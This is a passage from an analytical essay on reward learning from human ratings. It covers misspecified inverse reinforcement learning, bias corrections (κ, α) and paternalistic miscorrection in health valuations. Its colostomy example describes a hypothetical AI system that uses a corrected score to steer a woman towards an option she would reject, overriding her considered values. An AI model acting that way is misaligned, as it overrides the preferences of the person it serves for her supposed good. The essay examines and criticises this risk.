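In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which wrong models still lead to the right answer. Their results cover people who make a series of decisions, when the developer uses the usual model in which people are more likely to take better actions. If the developer needs the complete ranking of possible courses of action, the only harmless mistake is a wrong rationality parameter β. If the developer needs only the best one, the model still works for anyone who has some chance of taking every action but takes the best ones most often, whatever their rewards are.

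This matches the earlier result for impact bias, where ignoring a κ shared by every future doesn't change the ranking, but ignoring a κ of 2 for B alone does.

Skalse and Abate also show that a wrong discount factor can give the wrong best course of action. They expected a slightly wrong factor to do only slight damage, but left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) later found that they could not guarantee this. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all courses of action the same way, to 1. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, they cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two reward functions are nearly unrelated.

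Suppose, for example, that the inferred reward function contains a spurious bonus of 950 points for entering some situation and a spurious penalty of 1,000 for leaving it a year later. At a yearly discount factor of 0.95, the two cancel, so they have no effect on behaviour and the data cannot rule them out. If the person's true discount factor is 0.96, they add up to a loss of 10 points, far more than the difference between A and B. Larger spurious amounts would cause a larger error.

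A rater who gives a whole life a single number is not choosing step by step, so the result may not apply to her directly. It is more relevant to a developer who scores each year separately and adds up the discounted values. The developer can reduce the danger by ruling out implausible reward functions, such as those with huge bonuses and penalties. Skalse and Abate suggest restrictions of this kind, but warn that the true reward function must remain among those allowed.

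They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measured errors. Two reward functions can be very close and still rank the options differently in every choice. If one scores A 0.01 points above B and the other scores B 0.01 points above A, the squared distance between them is tiny, but maximising one would lead to the opposite decision from maximising the other. The objection is sound, although a wrong choice between futures that are truly almost equal in value loses very little. Their own theorems have the opposite limitation, because they describe what a wrong model could do in the worst case and do not estimate how often it would, which a developer has to find out by testing.

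### Predicting ratings and choices

The easiest test is to set some ratings aside, fit the error model to the rest, and check how well it predicts those set aside. This can expose a faulty formula. If the developer scores the wheelchair and the sister's company separately and adds the scores, she can check whether adding works by comparing the totals with ratings of descriptions that contain both. For projection bias, she can fit α to raters in some states, such as hungry or tired, and predict the answers of raters in others. Leaving out whole groups is a harder test than leaving out ratings at random, because ratings from the same group tend to share peculiarities.

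The test cannot determine κ for B, because a κ of 2 and a κ of 1 predict the same ratings. Good predictions of ratings therefore do not show that the values behind them are right.

A model with the wrong values can predict behaviour more accurately than one with the right values. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks is right 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes her goal could be right every time, but a few small mistakes about her plan would make it less accurate than the first. The first model would fail badly if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because it would predict that she carries on with the task. A developer could look for such cases and give more weight to the few predictions that depend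 most on what people value.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a woman who has nine days to do a tedious job and leaves it until the last one. After six days, a model that allowed only random mistakes gave a very high probability that she did not care about the job. When she finally did it, the model explained her behaviour by a high level of randomness, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave such a high probability that she did not care. Large swings in an estimate as data arrive are therefore a useful warning, but a wrong model can also produce a stable estimate. For example, with a κ of 1, the estimate for B would settle at −6.

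Changing the circumstances does not always reveal which explanation is right either. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment could reliably help him quit. The theory that he values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and does not value it both predict his behaviour accurately in a wide range of situations. People choose between the two using what they know about addiction, and the developer would need comparable knowledge about human forecasting.

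### Predicting later reports

A developer can use reports from people who have lived through an event to distinguish between explanations that she can't tell apart from ratings. Before the event, she writes down two predictions for each person, one from the raw forecast and one from the corrected forecast. Afterwards, she checks which was closer to the person's report. For B, the predictions would be −6 and −3, and a small group of residents would be enough to tell which was closer.

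Detecting a smaller bias requires more people. If an event lowers satisfaction by 2 points and κ is 1.25, forecasts overshoot by half a point. If individual errors have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, as in Christophe and Hansenne's study, the developer would need about 70 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the overshoot. She would need more to allow for a comparison group.

She should also test κ on kinds of event she did not use to estimate it. For example, she could estimate κ from job losses, house moves and divorces, use it to predict the reports of people who have become disabled, and then repeat this with each of the other kinds left out in turn. If κ varies widely from one kind of event to another, a κ estimated from familiar events is a poor guide to a new one. Estimating and testing κ on the same kinds of event would hide this.

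Following the same people gives more information than surveying different people at each stage. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of election polls. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points in polls of different people, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have switched to her while 4 per cent switched away. Similarly, suppose one group forecasts an average drop of 5 points and another group, living through the event, reports an average drop of 4. Everyone may have a κ of 1.25, or half may have forecast correctly while the other half forecast a drop of 5 and experienced one of 3. In the second case, applying a κ of 1.25 to everyone would halve the error for those who overestimated the drop, but create an error of 1 point for those who forecast it correctly.

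The test still uses the later report as the standard, so it cannot detect whether people have changed how they use the scale or lowered their hopes. Checking whether a correction that works two years after an event still works after twenty would also require a long wait.

### Varying κ and α

The developer will not know κ or α exactly, so she should recalculate the scores for every value she considers plausible and check whether the ranking changes. The ranking of A and B changes only if her range for κ extends above 1.5, in which case she should report that the choice depends on κ.

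She can do the same for α. Suppose she is comparing the future that raters forecast at −3 with a familiar one worth −2. The familiar future is better only if α is below 0.25. The rough estimate of 0.31 from the snack experiment is above that threshold, but the margin is too small to rely on a single experiment about hunger.

Different pairs of κ and α can fit the same forecasts, as they did for the stairs and the injured knee, so varying one number at a time can hide a problem. The developer should try combinations and keep those that fit the data.

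A stable ranking is only as trustworthy as the range of κ values tested. If psychologists have measured κ only for small and recent events, that range may not include the true value for life at seventy. The test also keeps the formulas fixed, so it does not reveal errors that neither formula describes, such as a false belief that wheelchair users cannot travel.

### Keeping several error models

If the ranking does change within the plausible range, the developer can keep several error models instead of picking one. She can then choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss, as Lazzati and Metelli recommend, though they add that even this option may not be safe enough. With κ anywhere between 1 and 2, the safest choice is A, which could still lose 1 point. If the developer is willing to lose at most half a point, she has to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

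She can also use the calculation to work out how much evidence she needs. Choosing A loses at most half a point if κ is no higher than about 1.71, and choosing B loses at most half a point if κ is at least 1.33. She therefore needs only enough reports to rule out one end of the range, which takes far fewer people than estimating κ precisely.

Lazzati and Metelli also point out that the safest score may not belong to any reward function that fits the data. If κ can only be 1 or 2, the safest score for B is still −4.5, even though the developer knows that score is wrong, so she should not treat it as an estimate of what B is worth.

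Standard probability theory can encourage that mistake. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers two sources that strongly conflict, such as a woman's statement that she wants avocado toast and her record of nearly always ordering cake. The usual method multiplies the probabilities from the two sources. Suppose one error model estimates B's value at −6 and another at −3, each with a standard error of half a point. Multiplying their probabilities gives an estimate of −4.5 with a smaller standard error, about 0.35, although both models give −4.5 a low probability.

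Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that when sources conflict because at least one rests on a wrong model, an AI system should consider a broader range of possible rewards. In one of their examples, Alice asks an assistant for the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. Her four options are a nine-hour flight for $1, a one-hour flight for $9, and two compromises between them. The assistant should treat any of the four as possibly the one she wants and ask her before booking. More generally, the system should go ahead with tasks on which the candidate rewards agree, but get more information before doing anything that would make it impossible to pursue one of those rewards later.

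For A and B, this would mean avoiding irreversible steps towards either future while the developer collects reports from people who live in B. However, a system that tries to account for every possible reward may do very little. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reduce this problem by having the system act wherever its sources agree, but it can then act on mistakes that the sources share. If every error model the developer keeps assumes that raters exaggerate the harm of disability, the system will detect no conflict and have no reason to ask, even if the raters were right.

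## When correction overrides what people want

Developers test a correction against later reports, which usually cover mood or satisfaction, but raters may also care about other things. Suppose a healthy woman scores life with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that lets waste drain into a bag, at −6. Two of those points reflect how unhappy she expects to be. The other four reflect things she would mind however she felt, such as losing control over a basic bodily function.

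Suppose that patients' moods fall by only a quarter as much as healthy people forecast, so κ is 4. Correcting her mood forecast alone changes the −2 to −0.5 and her score to −4.5. Dividing the whole score by 4 instead gives −1.5. If her only alternative is a treatment that she scores at −3, an AI system that relied on −1.5 would steer her towards the colostomy, although she would still prefer the other treatment after learning how patients feel. Collecting more mood reports would not expose the mistake, because they would confirm that κ is 4.

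Paternalistic miscorrection happens when a reward model treats a considered value as a forecasting error and an AI system then acts against that value for the person's supposed good. A considered value is one the person would keep after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. Illness and disability are the hardest cases, because healthy people misjudge how patients feel and may also have good reasons to want to stay healthy.

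### How wrong the mood forecasts are

*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 people with kidney failure with 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. The patients were connected to a machine that filtered their blood for about three hours, three times a week. For a week, all participants carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments, and they rated their mood each time from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). They also estimated their mood in a typical week and in imagined circumstances.

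| Average mood | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate of a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining life without kidney disease | 1.16 | Not asked |

Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by 1.05 points, from 0.67 to −0.38. The measured gap in mood between healthy people and dialysis patients was 0.13 points, which gives a κ of about 8. But the reported statistics are compatible with anything from no difference to one of about 0.3 points, so κ is probably above 3, with no clear upper limit.

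Only 35 per cent of the eligible patients agreed to take part. Those who declined but filled in a short questionnaire reported a similar average mood (0.74). Patients who coped worst may have died or stopped treatment before the study began. Riis and colleagues also could not rule out that patients used the mood scale differently, though they doubted it.

Later studies support them on this. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a telephone survey of people with Parkinson's disease. Half knew the call came from their clinic and half thought it was a general survey, but both groups reported the same satisfaction with life. In another study, patients with diabetes or emphysema and people without the condition rated it alongside 26 other circumstances, such as dandruff and an unpleasant boss. The patients ranked their own condition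 as less severe, relative to the other circumstances, than people without it did. They did not rate everything higher, so a shift in the scale cannot explain the difference.

Even the patients on dialysis, who lived with the illness, did not realize how little it affected their mood. They believed that their mood would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the 0.83 that Riis and colleagues measured in healthy people.

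An illness can do significant harm even if its effect on mood is small. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that adaptation involves judgement, coping strategies and a person's surroundings as well as fading sensation. A rater who knows she would adapt might still count the effort of adapting as part of the harm, and a mood score of 0.70 would not include it.

### Preferences that survive a better forecast

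Patients themselves say they would give up part of their lives to be healthy. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 colostomy patients, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public. The survey included a time trade-off question. According to Loewenstein and Ubel, colostomy patients who imagined having ten years to live would give up a median of 18 months to spend the rest without a colostomy, although their moods were similar to other people's. If they cared only about mood and judged it correctly, they should have offered almost nothing. Loewenstein and Ubel infer that people want health for reasons that measures of happiness don't capture.

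A weakness of this inference is that colostomy patients may wrongly believe, as the dialysis patients did, that they would be much happier without their illness. That forecasting error could account for some of the 18 months.

A developer who defers to people who have experienced both states may get different answers from current and former patients. Smith and colleagues found that former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as the public did. They suspect that former patients were applying a theory of how the colostomy had affected them instead of remembering what it was like.

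A more direct approach is to improve people's forecasts and see whether their preferences change. *Disability and Sunshine* (Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein, 2005) did the first part. As Loewenstein and Ubel describe the exercise, people recalled good and bad events in their own lives and considered whether their feelings had faded and whether the long-term effect was smaller than they would have predicted. Afterwards, they rated the quality of life of someone with paraplegia or a below-the-knee amputation higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

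Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2008), in *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations*, then tried an adaptation exercise on 1,117 Americans. Participants considered paraplegia, amputation, a colostomy or severe pain. They said how many years of life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to be rid of the condition, but did not rate quality of life. The exercise did not significantly change their answers (p = 0.20). Damschroder and colleagues speculate that it changes what people think an illness would feel like without changing what they would sacrifice to avoid it.

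The result fits the colostomy example, in which most of the woman's objection has nothing to do with mood. It is not conclusive, since an exercise that changed mood forecasts only slightly could have had an effect too small to detect. Participants who expected a condition to upset them less did value it more highly, so mood probably matters somewhat. For a developer, the result means that a κ estimated from quality-of-life ratings may be far too strong for choices about the same condition.

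*Considering Adaptation in Preference Elicitations*, a conference abstract by Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2005), mentions an earlier finding that a similar exercise raised the value people gave to life with paraplegia in "person trade-offs", which ask how many people with one condition a health service should treat in place of people with another. People may give more weight to mood when they decide for strangers than when they decide for themselves. Raters of imagined futures often judge strangers' lives, so their answers might change more than the time trade-offs did.

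Kahneman (2008) argues that when a sighted person says what she would give up to avoid blindness, "we are measuring fear". On this view, even the 4 points that the woman does not attribute to mood could be a kind of error. But fear of an unfamiliar condition cannot explain why people who already have a colostomy would give up 18 months to be without it.

Some preferences are hard to explain by mood. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a study by Bryce and colleagues in which participants compared two patients who died after a month in intensive care. One received better care, such as less pain or more say in treatment. Participants chose how much shorter this patient's life could be before the two lives seemed equally good. For a single improvement, the median answer was more than seven months. If only the quality of each month counted, the worse final month would have to be at least six times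 as bad as a healthy month is good. Some participants may have answered carelessly, but many people do care how a life ends, apart from how long the ending lasts.

Correcting for projection bias can override a value in a similar way. Loewenstein and Ubel note that a wine connoisseur may enjoy an ordinary glass less than a novice does, but they suspect that most connoisseurs would refuse to go back to being easily pleased. A thirty-year-old rater may likewise not want to become someone who no longer minds solitude. A full correction for α counts only the tastes she will have at seventy, so it ignores her present wish not to acquire them.

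Leaving every rating uncorrected can also harm people. Riis and colleagues point out that someone with a bowel disorder who overestimates how miserable a colostomy would make her may refuse an operation she needs. But the usual correction, which discounts fear of illness, is wrong for some conditions. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, report that pain patients value life in pain less than people without pain do. A model that had learned the usual correction would widen that gap.

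### The dispute in welfare economics

Economists disagree about when a government may treat a person's choice as a mistake. Many measure welfare by "decision utility", the values that people's choices reveal, which means that no choice can count as a mistake. Kahneman proposed "experience utility", which measures how good or bad people's experiences feel at the time. Loewenstein and Ubel object that a government using this measure could treat a rise in paraplegia as nearly harmless, because people adapt to the condition.

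Several economists have tried to keep choice as the standard while excluding mistaken choices. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if psychology or neuroscience showed that the person's brain was processing information badly when she made it. An alcoholic might, while sober, ask others to keep drink away from him, and then demand a drink when the craving returns. If craving distorts his thinking, the earlier request should count. When the remaining choices still conflict, their theory leaves the options unranked.

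Loewenstein and Ubel doubt that anyone can identify such malfunctions from brain activity. They expect that people will decide which choices to discard by judging which ones turn out badly, which would reintroduce experience utility. The problem is even harder for imagined futures, because a healthy person who dreads needing a wheelchair is not experiencing a craving, and no brain scan could separate her false beliefs about how she would feel from her love of walking.

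Kőszegi and Rabin argue in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) that choices can reveal errors if the economist makes a plausible assumption about what people want. Suppose that after a run of heads, a gambler would rather win $10 on tails than $11 on heads. She probably values money equally however the coin lands, so her choice reveals a false belief that tails is due. A developer could adapt this method by letting raters bet on the moods that colostomy patients report. A rater who bet heavily on misery would have a false belief about patients, whatever she thought of colostomies. The developer could use the bet to identify that error without treating her other reasons as mistakes.

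The case for correction is strongest when people's choices conflict with their own stated values. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a choice between two operations for colon cancer:

| Outcome | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cure without complications | 80% | 80% |
| Survival with one of four complications | 0% | 4% |
| Death | 20% | 16% |

Over 90 per cent of participants preferred each complication to death, which makes the second operation better for them, but most chose the first. Correcting that choice would rely on values the participants had stated themselves. The remaining participants said they would rather die than live with a colostomy or a wound that took a year to heal. They may well have been wrong about how they would feel, but their choice was consistent, and overriding it would mean rejecting what they said they wanted.

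Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden challenge the whole approach in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that economists who strip errors from choices imagine a perfectly rational chooser inside each person, whose choices are distorted by a faulty psychology. Nothing in psychology supports this picture. If someone chooses whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter, she might not be able to work out which she "really" prefers by reasoning better, because she may have no preference that is independent of how the options are displayed.

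Research on health values gives them some support. *Evidence of preference construction in a comparison of variants*, by Brazier and Dolan, compares two versions of the standard gamble to study whether such questions draw out preferences or help to create them. Loewenstein and Ubel note that patients who read about a treatment's risks before its benefits make different choices from those who read the benefits first. A developer who asks what a fully informed rater would want may therefore get different answers depending on the order in which the rater gets the information.

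The objection is weaker against correcting mood forecasts. When a healthy person predicts that dialysis patients are miserable, she makes a claim about other people's lives, which the developer can check without assuming an inner chooser. It is harder to decide how her overall rating should then change. If she has not decided how much mood matters compared with independence, the developer has no hidden weight to recover and can only ask her, which may shape her answer.

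Others say that the gap between patients and the public need not be an error by either group. *It must be awful for them* suggests that the gap may partly reflect different reference points. A healthy person judges an illness as a loss from full health, while a patient starts from the illness. If both are sound ways of judging, there is no automatic reason to replace the healthy person's view with the patient's.

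Rizzo and Whitman's practical objection in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009) is that, even if people have true preferences, a planner would need to know what these are, how strong each bias is, how biases interact, how people differ and how far they already correct themselves. Ratings of imagined futures raise all of these problems. A rater who has read that healthy people exaggerate the harm of disability may already have softened her answer, and applying a published κ would then correct it twice. Two errors may also cancel. If she exaggerates the harm of loneliness at seventy by a factor of 2 but gives her old age only half the weight that she would on reflection, her rating is already right, and removing only the exaggeration would make it wrong.

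One reply is that leaving a rating unchanged also requires an assumption, because a reward model has to give B some score and using the raw rating amounts to assuming that κ is 1. This is a good answer to the claim that raw ratings are neutral. It is a weaker defence of overriding a particular person, because a system that lacks the knowledge to correct her can often inform her and let her choose. Loewenstein and Ubel take roughly this position. They want people to learn how patients feel and to remain free to decide on other grounds.

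The people who decide what counts as an error have preferences too. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels let some participants remove options from other people's choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. These participants often removed the impatient options, believing that this helped, even though they could have given advice instead. They did so even when all the payments were delayed, so there was no immediate temptation. Their interventions fitted their ideals for themselves better than the temptations they wished they could resist.

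A developer could do the same without noticing. If he admires people who are content alone, he may think it obvious that raters overestimate how miserable they would be with few friends. He would then look for a κ above 1 and feel that he was helping them. This danger would be smaller if people whose values differ from his helped choose the error model.

### Whether a long experimental record is enough

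Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. They respond that they reinterpret feedback only where long-running experiments have found people less rational. This defence works well for most of the eight biases in the smaller of their two question sets, which include the gambler's fallacy, the neglect of base rates and insensitivity to sample size. Each question has a correct answer, and people who get it wrong can usually recognise their mistake once someone explains the reasoning.

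Impact bias meets only part of this standard. It has a long experimental record, but most of the studies compare predicted feelings with later ones. They do not establish that people would choose differently if they predicted correctly, and the exercise that Damschroder and colleagues tried left trade-offs unchanged. Levine and colleagues also dispute part of the record, attributing much of the measured gap to the wording of the questions. The defence therefore covers correcting what a rater expects to feel, provided that researchers have studied a similar event, but not correcting how much she minds the event overall.

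Correcting projection bias is easier to justify when the cause is a passing state such as hunger, because most people would accept that being hungry now should not affect what they order for next week. It is harder to justify when tastes change slowly, because no experiment can establish that a woman of thirty is less rational for judging old age by the values she holds now.

Horter and colleagues also cite evidence that people sometimes prefer a machine to follow the intention behind their words. This evidence supports correction when the person recognises the intention as her own. A patient who says "the left knee" while pointing at the right one will be glad of the correction. But the woman who scored a colostomy at −6 might see the corrected score of −1.5 and say that it is not what she meant.

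### Letting the rater judge the correction

A developer can avoid some of these problems by helping raters produce better answers themselves or by asking whether they accept a correction. Either method can also push raters towards the answer the developer expects.

The adaptation exercise is the mildest option because raters make any changes themselves. But it asks them to recall feelings that faded, and after recalling several, they may expect to recover from everything. A fairer version would also ask about troubles that did not fade. The developer could test whether the exercise steers raters by including a condition to which patients adapt poorly. If it raised ratings of that condition as much as ratings of paraplegia, it would be making raters more optimistic without making them more accurate. The developer should also record answers from a group that skips the exercise, so that others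 can see how much the exercise changed the ratings.

Developers can go further and teach people how to answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied people who compared short clips of a vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained points for coins and for reaching a goal. One rule for comparing clips adds up the points in each. Another measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones, so it may favour a clip with fewer points. The researchers tried to make people's answers follow a chosen rule by showing them the relevant calculations, training them or changing the question.

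The calculations and the training both brought participants' answers close to the chosen rule. But participants stopped following the rule when they had to apply their training to a new setting, which the researchers think may be due to fatigue. Changing the question had significant effects only for some rules in some settings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they aim to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves.

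The researchers could hold the points fixed in their game, but nobody can do that for life at seventy. If a developer trained raters to judge each future by how an average day would feel, they would stop mentioning independence or the wish to be near family. Their answers might then fit her error model perfectly, and the better fit would hide the fact that those preferences were missing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite findings that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system. A rater who had learned that healthy people are prejudiced against disability might give the answer she thought an AI system ought to learn.

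Showing raters their corrected scores lets them challenge the correction. The developer could tell a rater that she scored B at −6, that people living in B report about half the drop in satisfaction that others expect, and that the model's corrected score is −3. She could accept that score, reject it or choose another. People do not accept suggested corrections automatically. When Richelshagen and colleagues asked German students to compare corrected and uncorrected health values, the students mostly preferred their own.

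Raters may still accept a proposal out of deference, especially if it is presented as backed by research. To check, the developer could propose −3 to half the raters and an arbitrary −1 to the other half. If both groups accepted equally often, their agreement would be weak evidence of their values. A refusal is ambiguous too, because some people dislike admitting a mistake. Asking separately about expected mood and overall value would make either answer easier to interpret. The developer could also ask again some weeks later, with the information in a different order, and give more weight to answers that stay the same.

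The developer can also have the model store both the raw and corrected scores, along with the error model that connects them, and report when the two lead to different decisions. A has the higher raw score, but B scores higher after correction with a κ of 2, so the system would show the person concerned both results and let her decide. Keeping both scores also lets the developer undo a correction if later evidence goes against it. But an AI system usually needs one number to act on, so the developer's choice of default will settle most decisions. The labels matter too, because few people would choose a score marked "biased" over one marked "corrected", even if the correction was little more than a guess.

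Endorsement by raters is also limited because the person who approves a correction is often not the one who will live with the result. A healthy rater who accepts that life in a wheelchair is less bad than they predicted cannot consent for someone who would give up years of life to keep walking. An AI system that advises one person can ask her directly. For decisions that affect many people, Loewenstein and Ubel suggest gathering a random sample of the public, informing them thoroughly about how people in each condition feel from day to day, and giving them time to deliberate. The experts who brief the panel could influence its judgment through what they choose to present, so people who live with the condition should help decide what the panel hears.
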